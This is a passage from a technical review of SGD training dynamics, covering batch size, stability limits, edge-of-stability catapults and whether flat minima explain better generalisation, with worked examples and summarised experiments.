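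Schmid and Murray derive the general form of this push. On average, the weights move downhill on L(w) + ½ tr(VH), where V is now the covariance matrix of the weights and H is the Hessian. This pushes the weights away from places where the loss curves steeply in the directions the weights fluctuate. To test the theory, they trained 256 copies of a small network, all starting from the same weights, on two kinds of handwritten digit. Predictions of the average weights were less accurate without the ½ tr(VH) term, especially with smaller batches. The effect was small over the 200 steps they followed.

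Zhu and colleagues found more direct evidence of a falling noise floor. As SGD continued from the gradient-descent solution, tr(HC) fell to about a ten-millionth of its starting value, so the curvature, the noise or both fell sharply in the directions that matter. However, they used a tiny training set with some false labels, and the drop could come from a better fit to each example as well as from a flatter region of the loss surface. Tracking tr(C) and the largest eigenvalues of H through the second part of the AlexNet run would show which of the two lowered the loss there.

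### From a small movement to an error

The loss can rise without accuracy falling. A correctly classified image becomes an error only if its score z crosses zero, the decision boundary. Moving the weights by d changes z by roughly ∇zᵀd, so whether z crosses zero depends on its starting value and on how sensitive it is to the weights.

Suppose that the noise at B = 1,000 gives the score of every image a standard deviation of 0.2. At B = 32 it is √31.25 times as large, or about 1.12. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the chance that the network misclassifies an image at a given moment is:

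| Score without noise | Loss without noise | Chance of error, B = 1,000 | Chance of error, B = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.13 | Practically zero | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.007 | Practically zero | 0.0004% |

The same noise doesn't change the prediction for the confidently classified image, but it makes the first image wrong a third of the time. The drop in training accuracy therefore depends on how many images have low scores at the switch. On the test set, some misclassified images will cross the boundary and become correct, which offsets part of the drop in test accuracy. If the network has fitted the training set almost perfectly, nearly every training image that crosses the boundary becomes an error.

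Zhao (2018), in *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning*, explains the whole experiment by examples near the boundary. Zhao proposes that the earlier layers of a network turn the images into features that a linear classifier can separate, and that the last layer looks for the separator with the widest margin. On this account, gradient descent separates the classes but does not widen the margin, so some examples are left right at the boundary. SGD pushes them across the boundary, which causes the jump in training error. It then finds a wider margin and so generalises better. Zhao relied on the published curves and ran no new experiment on this point.

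Zhao describes the first part of the experiment as full-batch gradient descent, but each batch held only 1,000 images. Zhao also says each part ran for 2,500 steps, when it ran for 25,000. The first mistake matters more for the argument because both parts used SGD, so a difference in kind between GD and SGD cannot explain what happened when the batch size changed.

### Do large batches leave the margin narrow?

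The claim that gradient descent does not widen the margin is provably false for linear classifiers. Let the score of example i be zᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, with the signs chosen so that a positive score means a correct classification. The example's distance from the boundary is zᵢ/|w|, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. Doubling w doubles every score without moving the boundary, which is why Zhao warns that the margin needs a careful definition.

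Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on the logistic loss, the cross-entropy for two classes, approaches the widest possible margin on separable data. After t steps at a fixed, small enough learning rate, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ points in the direction with the widest margin, and ρ(t) remains bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of w therefore approaches that of ŵ as log t grows.

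Because of the shape of the loss, the gradient from an example with a large score z is roughly proportional to e⁻ᶻ. An example with a score of 10 has a gradient about 22,000 times as large as one with a score of 20. Only the examples nearest the boundary still have much effect on the weights, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

The gap to the widest margin shrinks very slowly, like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the gap. At this rate, another 25,000 steps after the first 25,000 would close only about 6% of the remaining gap.

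Nacson, Srebro and Soudry prove that SGD has the same limit and the same rate as gradient descent. In their formula for n examples, the leading term is ŵ log(ηt/n), which does not depend on the batch size. At the same learning rate, batches of 1,000 and batches of 32 should therefore widen the margin at about the same pace per step, apart from the bounded remainder. However, their proof requires the learning rate to be below a limit. When batches are drawn independently, that limit is proportional to the batch size, so switching from batches of 1,000 to batches of 32 lowers it by a factor of about 31.

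Neither theorem covers AlexNet. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extend the result for gradient descent to linear networks of any depth. Soudry and colleagues extend it to a non-linear network if training changes only one layer and the units eventually stop switching on and off. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by SGD with momentum, at a constant learning rate, and saw what a slowly widening margin would lead one to expect:

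| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation error kept falling after the network had fitted almost every training image, but the validation loss rose because growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining mistakes. The jump in the switching experiment was different, because the test loss and the test error both rose.

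Only the part of Zhao's explanation that links low scores to sudden errors still holds. This link doesn't require large-batch training to stop widening the margin. The margin approaches its maximum so slowly that many examples could still have had low scores after 25,000 steps, and the increase in noise would then have pushed some of them across the boundary.

If the training loss was low, few training images can have been near the decision boundary. For an image on the boundary or on the wrong side of it, another class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most ½ and the loss is at least 0.69. With an average training loss of 0.05, for example, at most 7% of the images could be there. Long training also makes predictions less sensitive to noise by increasing the scores. In a linear classifier, a given change in the weights changes a score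 by the same amount however large the weights are, so it takes a larger change to reverse a high score, even if the boundary has not moved.

The last step in Zhao's explanation, that a wider margin improves test accuracy, has some support. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) cites standard mathematical bounds under which linear classifiers with wide margins generalise well. But there is no evidence that the small-batch part widened the margin more than further large-batch training would have.

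Measuring the scores would settle both points. To test whether low scores caused the drop in accuracy, one would record the score of every training image just before the switch and after each of the next 100 steps. If they did, the new errors should come mainly from the images that had the lowest scores before the switch, and it should be possible to predict their number from those scores and the size of the fluctuations. To test the claim about wider margins, one would add the missing control run, another 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, and compare its distances from the boundary in the last layer with those after the small-batch part. These distances should be divided by the typical length of the feature vectors, so that a change of scale does not count as a wider margin. If the small-batch network had no wider margin but still did better on the test set, Zhao's explanation of the better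 accuracy would be wrong.

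## Whether the large-batch solution is unstable for small batches

The loss of Sagun and colleagues' AlexNet could have jumped even if the network fitted its training images so well that there was no visible noise floor, because small-batch steps can diverge from a solution to which large-batch steps converge. Each batch has its own loss with its own curvature. If the loss curves much more steeply on a few batches than on average, the steps on those batches can overshoot by more than the other steps correct.

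### Stability with one weight

Wu, Ma and E, in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018), derive a condition for this. Suppose there is a single weight w and example i has the loss ½aᵢw². Every example then fits exactly at w = 0, where all the gradients are zero. With a batch size of 1, SGD picks an example at random and multiplies w by 1 − ηaᵢ. On average, a step multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by

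mean of (1 − ηaᵢ)² = (1 − ηa)² + η²s²

Here a is the mean of the curvatures aᵢ, which is the sharpness in this problem. Their standard deviation s is the non-uniformity, a measure of how much the curvature varies from one example to another. The minimum is stable if the squared distance does not grow:

(1 − ηa)² + η²s² ≤ 1

For gradient descent, only the term (1 − ηa)² matters, which gives the limit a ≤ 2/η. SGD adds a second term, η²s², so it can be unstable where gradient descent is stable.

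Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the curvature by B. As long as the batch is a small part of the training set, the condition becomes

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B ≤ 1

Since (1 − ηa)² cannot be negative, s can be at most √B/η. Reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 32 lowers this limit from 31.6/η to 5.7/η but leaves the limit on the sharpness at 2/η.

A stable solution can have non-uniformity s = √B/η only if its sharpness is exactly 1/η. The permitted non-uniformity shrinks to zero as the sharpness approaches 2/η, so a solution near this limit for gradient descent is especially likely to become unstable when the batch size is reduced.

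The theory has two restrictions. First, a reviewer for NIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, pointed out in a published review that the derivation needs the gradient of every example to vanish at the minimum. Otherwise additive noise keeps the weights moving even when the steps are stable. Second, for networks with many weights, s² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (1/n) Σ Hᵢ² − H², where Hᵢ is the Hessian of example i. Meeting the condition in this case guarantees stability, but a solution that violates it may still be stable. For a real network, √B/η is therefore more of a guide than a strict limit.

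### Two minima with the same sharpness

Wu, Ma and E illustrate the effect with two examples whose losses are

ℓ₁(x) = min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and ℓ₂(x) = min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}

Both losses are zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. The two minima of the average loss are equally deep and equally sharp, but the examples agree on the curvature only at x = 0. With η = 0.7:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of ℓ₁ | 2 | 0.2 |
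| Curvature of ℓ₂ | 2 | 3.8 |
| Sharpness a | 2 | 2 |
| Non-uniformity s | 0 | 1.8 |
| Growth of squared distance per step, gradient descent | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Growth of squared distance per step, SGD with B = 1 | 0.16 | 1.75 |

(The paper's text gives half the correct second derivatives, but its value of s is right.)

Near x = 1, a step on ℓ₁ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.86, and a step on ℓ₂ multiplies it by −1.66. The overshoots on ℓ₂ outweigh the shrinkage on ℓ₁, so in a typical run the distance grows by about 20% per step. Wu, Ma and E started SGD only 0.00001 away from x = 1. The loss spiked, and the weight then settled at x = 0. At 20% growth per step, SGD takes roughly 60 steps to leave x = 1. SGD that started near x = 0 always stayed there, and gradient descent stayed at whichever minimum it started near. At learning rates below about 0.55, x = 1 would be stable for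 SGD too.

In this example a barrier separates the two minima, but instability does not require one. Take the valley ½(1 + x²)y² used earlier and suppose that it is the average of two examples with losses ½y² and ½(1 + 2x²)y². The curvature across the valley then has mean a = 1 + x² and standard deviation s = x². At x = 4 these are 17 and 16. With η = 0.1, a step multiplies y² on average by

- 0.49 for gradient descent,
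- 0.49 + 0.26 = 0.75 for batches of 10 independent draws,
- 0.49 + 2.56 = 3.05 for a batch size of 1.

Training with batches of 10 can settle at x = 4. After a switch to a batch size of 1, any small displacement in y grows rapidly and the loss rises sharply. As with the full gradient, the weights then move along the valley towards smaller x. Below about x = 3.2 the small-batch steps are stable again, and the loss can fall back to zero with no noise floor, because every point on the valley floor fits both examples exactly.

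### Switching from gradient descent to SGD

Wu, Ma and E tested the theory by training a fully connected network with 898,510 weights on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images. In a second version, they added 200 images with random labels. They used the squared error because the curvature of the cross-entropy vanishes as the fit becomes perfect, which makes the quadratic approximation unsuitable.

They first trained by gradient descent with η = 0.1, for which the sharpness limit is 20. The solutions had a sharpness of 19.7 on the correctly labelled data and 19.9 on the data with random labels. Their non-uniformity was 45.2 and 51.7. From these two solutions they continued with SGD at the same learning rate or with gradient descent at a higher one:

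| Data and starting accuracy | Continuation | Limit | Value at start | Left the solution? | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, 80.04% | SGD, B = 1 | s ≤ 10 | 45.2 | Yes | 80.73% |
| | SGD, B = 4 | s ≤ 20 | 45.2 | Yes | 80.40% |
| | Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | a ≤ 6.7 | 19.7 | Yes | 80.26% |
| | Gradient descent, η = 0.5 | a ≤ 4 | 19.7 | Yes | 80.39% |
| 200 random labels, 71.44% | SGD, B = 100 | s ≤ 100 | 51.7 | No | 70.90% |
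| | SGD, B = 4 | s ≤ 20 | 51.7 | Yes | 72.42% |
| | Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | a ≤ 6.7 | 19.9 | Yes | 72.69% |
| | Gradient descent, η = 0.5 | a ≤ 4 | 19.9 | Yes | 72.52% |

In the runs that left the large-batch solution, training accuracy and sharpness both dropped within a few steps. Training error then fell slowly while sharpness hardly changed. Accuracy followed a similar course when Sagun and colleagues switched methods mid-run. Gradient descent with a higher learning rate had much the same effect as SGD, so the effect does not require gradient noise.

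All eight outcomes match the limits, but the run with B = 100 is weaker support than it seems. Its sharpness of 19.9 was so close to 20 that the full one-weight condition would permit a non-uniformity of only about 14. If the steepest direction were the most non-uniform one, the squared distance would have grown by about a quarter at each step. The weights did not move away, so either the two directions differ or the one-weight condition is too strict for this network.

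The experiment also does not show that the weights reached a separate basin. Wu, Ma and E describe an escape from one global minimum to another, but they measured accuracy and sharpness, not the loss along a path between the solutions. One NIPS reviewer found it unclear whether a similar switch, shown at the start of the paper, had led to a different minimum.

A smaller batch size tightens only the limit on non-uniformity, which does not by itself explain why small batches lead to flatter solutions. Wu, Ma and E found that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional in the networks they trained, so a limit on one restricts the other. This proportionality does not follow from the stability condition. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with η = 0.01, the non-uniformity was about 350 after gradient descent and about 100 after SGD with B = 4, for which the limit is 200.

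### Waiting to cross a barrier

Keskar and colleagues had pictured small-batch noise pushing the weights out of a sharp basin. Dai and Zhu (2018), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate how long this takes. They replace the separate steps of SGD by continuous motion and assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions. If the gradient of a single example has variance v in each direction, the average time to cross a barrier of height ΔL is proportional to

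exp(2BΔL / (ηv))

The constant in front of the exponential depends on the curvature at the minimum and at the lowest pass over the barrier. The batch size is in the exponent, so it has a large effect. If the exponent is 1 for batches of 32, it is 31.25 for batches of 1,000, and crossing takes about ten trillion times as long.

In this model, large-batch training stays in a sharp basin for any practical length of time, as Keskar and colleagues proposed. Dai and Zhu add that the preference for flat minima does not depend on the batch size if training runs long enough, but this may take time exponential in the number of weights.

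The formula fits the 2017 experiment poorly. Noise normally takes a long and unpredictable time to push training over a barrier, but the loss jumped as soon as the batch size changed. Noise could have pushed training over a very low barrier at once, but Sagun and colleagues saw no barrier on the straight line. Wu, Ma and E make the same argument about their own runs, which left the starting solution within a few steps. One of the NIPS reviewers agreed that such a fast escape supports instability over noise-driven crossing as the explanation.

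### Leaving by instability

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, explain the speed by feedback between the loss and the noise. Near a minimum, gradient noise adds ½η² tr(HC)/B to the expected loss at each step, where H is the Hessian and C the covariance of the single-example gradients. With the squared error, the gradient of an example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. The noise therefore grows as the errors grow. Close to an exact fit, C is roughly 2L times H, where L is the current loss, and so

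next loss ≥ γL, where γ ≈ η²‖H‖²/B

Here ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. If γ is above 1, each step raises the expected loss, which strengthens the noise and raises the loss further. With γ = 4, the loss takes 10 steps to climb from 10⁻⁶ to about 1, and 20 steps from 10⁻¹². If the noise kept a constant strength instead, the loss could rise at most in proportion to the number of steps.

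Because C ≈ 2LH is only an approximation, Wu, Wang and Su include a factor μ that measures how strongly the noise aligns with the steep directions. They proved lower bounds on μ for some simple models and found values of about 1 for a convolutional network, even when they made the network more than a hundred times larger.

They then trained several networks almost to convergence with gradient descent and switched to SGD at the same learning rate. Gradient descent was stable at these solutions, so only the random choice of examples could drive the weights away. In the small-scale experiments, SGD reached a region of high loss within 10 steps. The loss also grew exponentially after the switch in two much larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-110, trained on the full CIFAR-10 data.

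Since γ is inversely proportional to B, reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 32 multiplies γ by 31.25. A solution with γ = 0.1 before the switch would have γ = 3.1 afterwards. The loss would then grow at least threefold per step until the quadratic approximation broke down.

### Why training ends near a stability limit

Changing the batch size can destabilise a solution only if the solution is close enough to a stability limit. Full-batch training often ends that close. Wu, Ma and E found that gradient descent at η = 0.1 ended with a sharpness of 19.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 19.8 on CIFAR-10, just below the limit of 20, although many flatter solutions existed.

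Cohen and colleagues showed that this is typical. Gradient descent tends to increase the sharpness while it is below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, it hovers at or just above that value, a regime they call the edge of stability. In one run they lowered the learning rate after 6,000 steps, which raised 2/η from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new value, so the learning rate had been limiting it.

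With extremely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 rose from about 6 to over 2,200. Keeping the step size small enough to stay below the stability limit throughout would have required at least 50 times as many steps as training at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues do not know why sharpness rises during training, an effect called progressive sharpening. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

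The cross-entropy loss is an exception, because its sharpness usually drops late in training. The curvature p(1 − p) of each example shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct label, so a network that has trained for a very long time may have moved away from the edge of stability.

With SGD, the sharpness levels off below 2/η, if it levels off at all, and smaller batches keep it lower. The sharpness of the full loss is therefore not enough to tell whether small-batch training is close to instability.

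### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, which they revised in 2025, identify a quantity that does settle at 2/η. A step along the batch gradient ĝ changes the loss of that same batch by about

−η|ĝ|² + ½η² ĝᵀH_Bĝ

where H_B is the Hessian of the batch's own loss. The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of curvature along the step. Averaged over batches, the cost exceeds the gain when

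E[ĝᵀH_Bĝ] / E[|ĝ|²] > 2/η

The left-hand side is the batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches with larger gradients. For gradient descent near a minimum, it equals the ordinary sharpness if the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

In the example with two minima, each batch is one example, and the batch sharpness is the mean of the cubed curvatures divided by the mean of the squared ones. At x = 0 it is 2, below the limit 2/η = 2/0.7 = 2.86. At x = 1, the unstable minimum, it is 3.79, which is correctly above the limit. By this measure, SGD becomes unstable at x = 1 when η exceeds 0.53, slightly lower than the exact value of 0.55 from the condition of Wu, Ma and E. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that if the batch sharpness is sufficiently far above 2/η, the mean squared batch gradient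 grows exponentially in the quadratic approximation.

They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with the squared error. The batch sharpness rose and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size and learning rate they show. The sharpness of the full loss levelled off at the same time but at a lower value, and this value was lower for smaller batches.

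To find out whether 2/η was really a stability limit, they changed the settings in the middle of training, using 32,000 images:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | A spike in the loss, then a batch sharpness near the new, lower 2/η |
| Smaller batches | A higher batch sharpness and a spike in the loss, then a return to 2/η |
| Lower learning rate | A brief fall in the batch sharpness, then renewed progressive sharpening |
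| Larger batches | A lower batch sharpness, then renewed progressive sharpening |

A spike of this kind is a catapult, a sudden rise in loss when the steps become unstable, after which training settles in a flatter region. Sagun and colleagues also cut the batch size in this way. The sharpness of the full loss cannot explain the catapult, because it was below 2/η before the cut and the cut did not move that limit. Andreyev and Beneventano also saw catapults at the edge without any change of settings, when several unusually steep batches came in a row by chance.

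### Swings from noise and swings from curvature

The weights also swing when training is stable, because of the noise floor. Andreyev and Beneventano show that one tempting measure cannot distinguish these swings from instability. It is similar to the batch sharpness but uses the Hessian H and gradient ∇L of the full loss:

E[ĝᵀHĝ] / |∇L|²

On the parabola ½hw², let V be the variance of w and σ² that of the single-example gradients. The average of ĝᵀHĝ is h(h²V + σ²/B), and the average of |∇L|² is h²V. Substituting the steady value V = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh)) gives a ratio of exactly 2/η, however small the curvature h is. The ratio was also close to 2/η through most of training in their networks. It shows that the weights are swinging but doesn't identify the cause.

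To test whether noise or curvature causes the swings, Andreyev and Beneventano reduced the batch size or raised the learning rate at different times during training. If noise is the cause, the swings widen and quickly settle at a new level. If curvature is the cause, the weights are already at the limit of stability, and the change throws them into a different region (a catapult). They saw catapults only when the batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. Earlier changes only widened the swings.

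The two kinds of swing differ because each batch has its own gradient and its own curvature. If every example has the same curvature, as on the parabola above, s is zero and no batch size can destabilise the steps. Adding noise to the full gradient also leaves the curvature unchanged. With SGD, the sharpness settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found that it did not when they added noise to gradient descent, either equally in all directions or separately for each weight. It did when they weighted the examples randomly at each step, which varies the curvature as well as the gradient.

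All these experiments used image classification, mostly at a constant learning rate, and none used momentum or Adam. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) extended them to SGD with momentum β in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. The batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, with a broad transition between them. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, these levels are 2 and 38, compared with 20 without momentum. Momentum therefore allows sharper solutions in large-batch training but forces flatter ones in small-batch training. As in the experiments without momentum, cutting the batch size caused catapults.

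However, there is no proof that crossing these levels makes training with momentum unstable. Andreyev and colleagues also define batch sharpness differently, dividing ĝᵀH_Bĝ by |ĝ|² for each batch before averaging. At x = 1 in the example with two minima, their definition gives 2, which is below 2/η even though SGD without momentum is unstable there.

There is less evidence for Adam. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a version of batch sharpness adjusted for Adam's step sizes. For ResNet-32 with batches of 1,000, it levelled off at 3/η to 4/η, compared with a corresponding full-batch limit of 38/η. The level was inversely proportional to η, as expected at a stability limit, but the experiments do not establish that it is one.

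### How far the sharpness settles below 2/η

Andreyev and Beneventano left open what determines the sharpness of the full loss under SGD. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) derive a formula for this sharpness by balancing progressive sharpening against the push towards flatter regions that oscillating weights receive.

Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and let the sharpness be 2/η + y. A step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy) and adds noise with variance η²σ², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient in that direction. The sharpness changes at each step by about

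η(k − ½rx²)

Here k is the rate of progressive sharpening, and r measures how strongly a swing pushes the sharpness down. For the sharpness to stay level, the average of x² must be 2k/r. For the swings to stay equally wide, y must satisfy

2k/r = (1 + ηy)² · 2k/r + η²σ²

When ηy is small, this gives y ≈ −ηrσ²/(4k), and the sharpness settles at

2/η − ηrσ²/(4k)

The gap below 2/η depends on four quantities:

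- The learning rate η increases the gap, because it turns gradient noise into larger movements.
- The noise σ² increases it, because swings caused by noise do part of the work that would otherwise require instability. It is inversely proportional to the batch size.
- The push r increases it, because each swing then lowers the sharpness more.
- The sharpening rate k decreases it, because only wider swings can hold back faster sharpening.

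Without noise the gap is zero, which is the edge of stability for gradient descent.

Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. For a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with gradient descent, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, it was 202 with gradient descent and 131 with batches of 50.

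If the gap is inversely proportional to the batch size B, a log-log plot of the gap against B has a slope of −1. The measured slope for the fully connected network was −1.27. Drawing batches without repetition explains a small part of the difference, since the factor 1 − B/n alone steepens the expected slope to about −1.07 between batch sizes of 50 and 1,000. Liao and colleagues suggest that k and r also vary somewhat with the batch size. They did not confirm the absolute size of the gap, which is very sensitive to the method of measuring k.

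The formula may not hold far from these conditions, because it assumes that k and r stay constant and that the noise is not too strong. Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law relating the gap to the batch size in their networks. They also found that the final sharpness depends on the history of the run. When they lowered the learning rate midway, the sharpness ended lower than if they had used the lower rate from the start.

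If k and r do not change, the formula implies that switching from batches of 1,000 to batches of 32 makes the gap about 31 times as wide. A network that had settled just under 2/η would then be sharper than its new equilibrium, so its sharpness would have to fall. The formula gives the equilibrium sharpness before and after the switch, but not how violently the network moves between them.

### Which kind of jump Sagun and colleagues saw

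The 2017 run could well have produced a catapult. It used SGD without momentum at a constant learning rate, and in that setting the batch sharpness tends to hover around 2/η. If the batch sharpness had reached that level after 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, it would probably have been higher when measured on batches of 32 at the same weights. The switch would then have made the steps unstable, as it did in the experiments of Andreyev and Beneventano.

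But the network may not have been near the edge. If its loss was the cross-entropy, as is usual in image classification, its sharpness could have dropped during 500 epochs of training. The learning rate may also have been too low for the limit to matter, as it was at the lower rates Lee and Lee tried. In either case, a higher noise floor could have caused the jump. The two causes can also act together, with stable swings in most directions and instability in one or two.

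The published curves are consistent with both instability and noise, since either can raise the loss within the 100 steps between two measurements. The later fall in loss does not distinguish them, because catapults and noise can both move the weights to flatter regions. The lack of a barrier does not rule out instability, which can raise the loss inside a single valley.

The most direct check would be to take the weights at the end of the large-batch part, compute the batch sharpness for many random batches of 32, and compare it with 2/η. This would need no further training. A value clearly above 2/η would be evidence of a catapult, and one clearly below it would be evidence for the noise floor.

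The shape of the jump would also help show whether the solution is unstable. If the loss is only rising to a new noise floor, its average increases most in the first step and by less in each later one, whereas if the steps are unstable, the increases grow from step to step until the weights reach a different region.

One could also restart training from the same weights with batches of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32. If only the noise floor changes, each halving of the batch size should roughly double the excess loss. If the steps become unstable, the excess loss should follow this pattern down to some batch size, then jump far above what the pattern predicts.

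## Whether flatness or noise explains the better test accuracy

When Sagun and colleagues cut the batch size from 1,000 to 32, the loss jumped, and test accuracy ended about one percentage point higher. Gradient noise and instability can each explain the jump but not the gain in accuracy, since the loss could have risen and fallen again without the network improving. If the small batches caused the gain, and not just the longer training, they may have led to a flatter solution that did better on new data because it was flatter. Or the noise may have favoured better solutions in some other way, with flatness as a side effect. The same two explanations could account for the difference between separate large-batch and small-batch runs, which provide almost all the evidence.

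### How much sharper the large-batch solutions were

Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by looking for the highest loss close to a solution w. Each weight wᵢ may move by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1), which defines a small box around w. Their measure is

100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

With ε = 0.001, the averages over five runs were:

| Network | Sharpness, batch 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch | Ratio | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
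|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.23 | 205.14 | 167 | 0.22 |
| F2 | 1.39 | 310.64 | 223 | 4.57 |
| C1 | 28.58 | 707.23 | 25 | 2.78 |
| C2 | 8.68 | 925.32 | 107 | 1.98 |
| C3 | 29.85 | 258.75 | 9 | 3.13 |
| C4 | 12.83 | 421.84 | 33 | 5.27 |

When the training loss is close to zero, a value of 707 means the loss reaches about 7 somewhere in the box. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so moving the weights of C1's large-batch solution by little more than 0.001 each can make the network much worse than guessing. Around the small-batch solution, the highest loss found was about 0.3. The search took only ten steps of a standard optimiser, so the true maxima may be higher.

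High loss might occur only in a tiny part of the box, so Keskar and colleagues also searched random 100-dimensional slices. The sharpness values were lower, but the large-batch solutions were still much sharper than the small-batch ones, at 137 against 2.2 for C1 and 25 against 0.95 for C2.

They mainly argue that sharpness matters because the loss on new data is shifted relative to the training loss, and this shift raises the loss more at a sharp minimum. They also mention the description-length argument that models generalise better when they take less information to write down. If the loss may rise by 0.005, a weight with curvature 1 must be accurate to within 0.1 and a weight with curvature 100 to within 0.01, so the sharper solution takes one more decimal digit per weight.

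In all six networks, the sharper solutions had lower test accuracy. But a larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger accuracy gap. F1 has the second-largest sharpness ratio and almost no accuracy gap, while C3 has the smallest ratio and a gap of three points. Data augmentation also weakens the argument that flatness explains the better accuracy, because with it the large-batch version of C4 was more accurate than the small-batch version, even though the large-batch solutions were still relatively sharp.

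### The same network with a different curvature

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its output for any input. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn an input z into max(0, z). For any positive α, max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). Therefore, in a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every prediction the same.

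A network with one hidden unit outputs b·max(0, ax), and the correct output for x = 1 is 1. For positive a, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a perfect fit, its curvature is b² along a and a² along b, and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is a² + b². Rescaling the weights (a, b) from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) reduces the curvature along a from 1 to 0.01 and increases the curvature along b from 1 to 100. The largest eigenvalue rises from 2 to about 100, but the test error stays the same because the network still computes the same function.

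The same happens in larger networks. The first layer's part of the Hessian shrinks 100-fold, and the second layer's part grows 100-fold. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of any such solution arbitrarily large, and in deeper networks it can do this to many eigenvalues at once. Keskar's box measure has the same weakness. If the first layer's weights are small enough, the box contains a point where they are all zero, so the network gives the same output for every input at that point. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with the version of the measure that uses random slices.

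The objection shows that a sharp solution can generalise well, but not that training finds such solutions. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, reply that SGD does not target them. Rescaling also cannot make this solution flatter than it is at (1, 1), because for positive weights a² + b² is never less than 2ab, which is 2 at a perfect fit. Flatness might still guarantee good generalisation, even though sharp solutions can generalise well too.

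The scale of the weights could also account for part of the difference in flatness that Keskar and colleagues measured. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying all of that layer's weights by 3 leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 9. The small-batch solutions lay 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as the large-batch ones, so their weights may have been larger, which would have made the solutions look flatter.

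### Correcting for scale

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is to let each weight move in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the largest rise in loss when each weight wᵢ moves by at most ρ|wᵢ|. In the example, a and b can each grow by the factor 1 + ρ, so the product ab grows from 1 to (1 + ρ)². The loss rises by exactly the same amount at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), about 2ρ².

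In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They ranked networks by sharpness and by test error, then computed a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings agree on the order of every pair of networks and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Adaptive sharpness still falls when a classifier simply becomes more confident, so they also computed a version that first brings the network's outputs to a standard scale.

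| Networks | Differences between them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 image transformers, ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of the image model CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; on altered kinds of image, flatter versions did worse |
| 50 versions of the language model BERT | Random seed only | Correlation no higher than 0.04 |
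| 200 ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, sharpness penalty | Strong correlation within groups with the same augmentation, weak or negative overall |
| 200 image transformers, CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive correlation even within groups |

The BERT result is striking because the error on one of the test sets ranged from 45% to 95%, so there were large differences for sharpness to predict. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues included only networks with at most 1% training error, so that poor fits would not distort the comparison. They tried twelve definitions of sharpness, and none predicted test error consistently.

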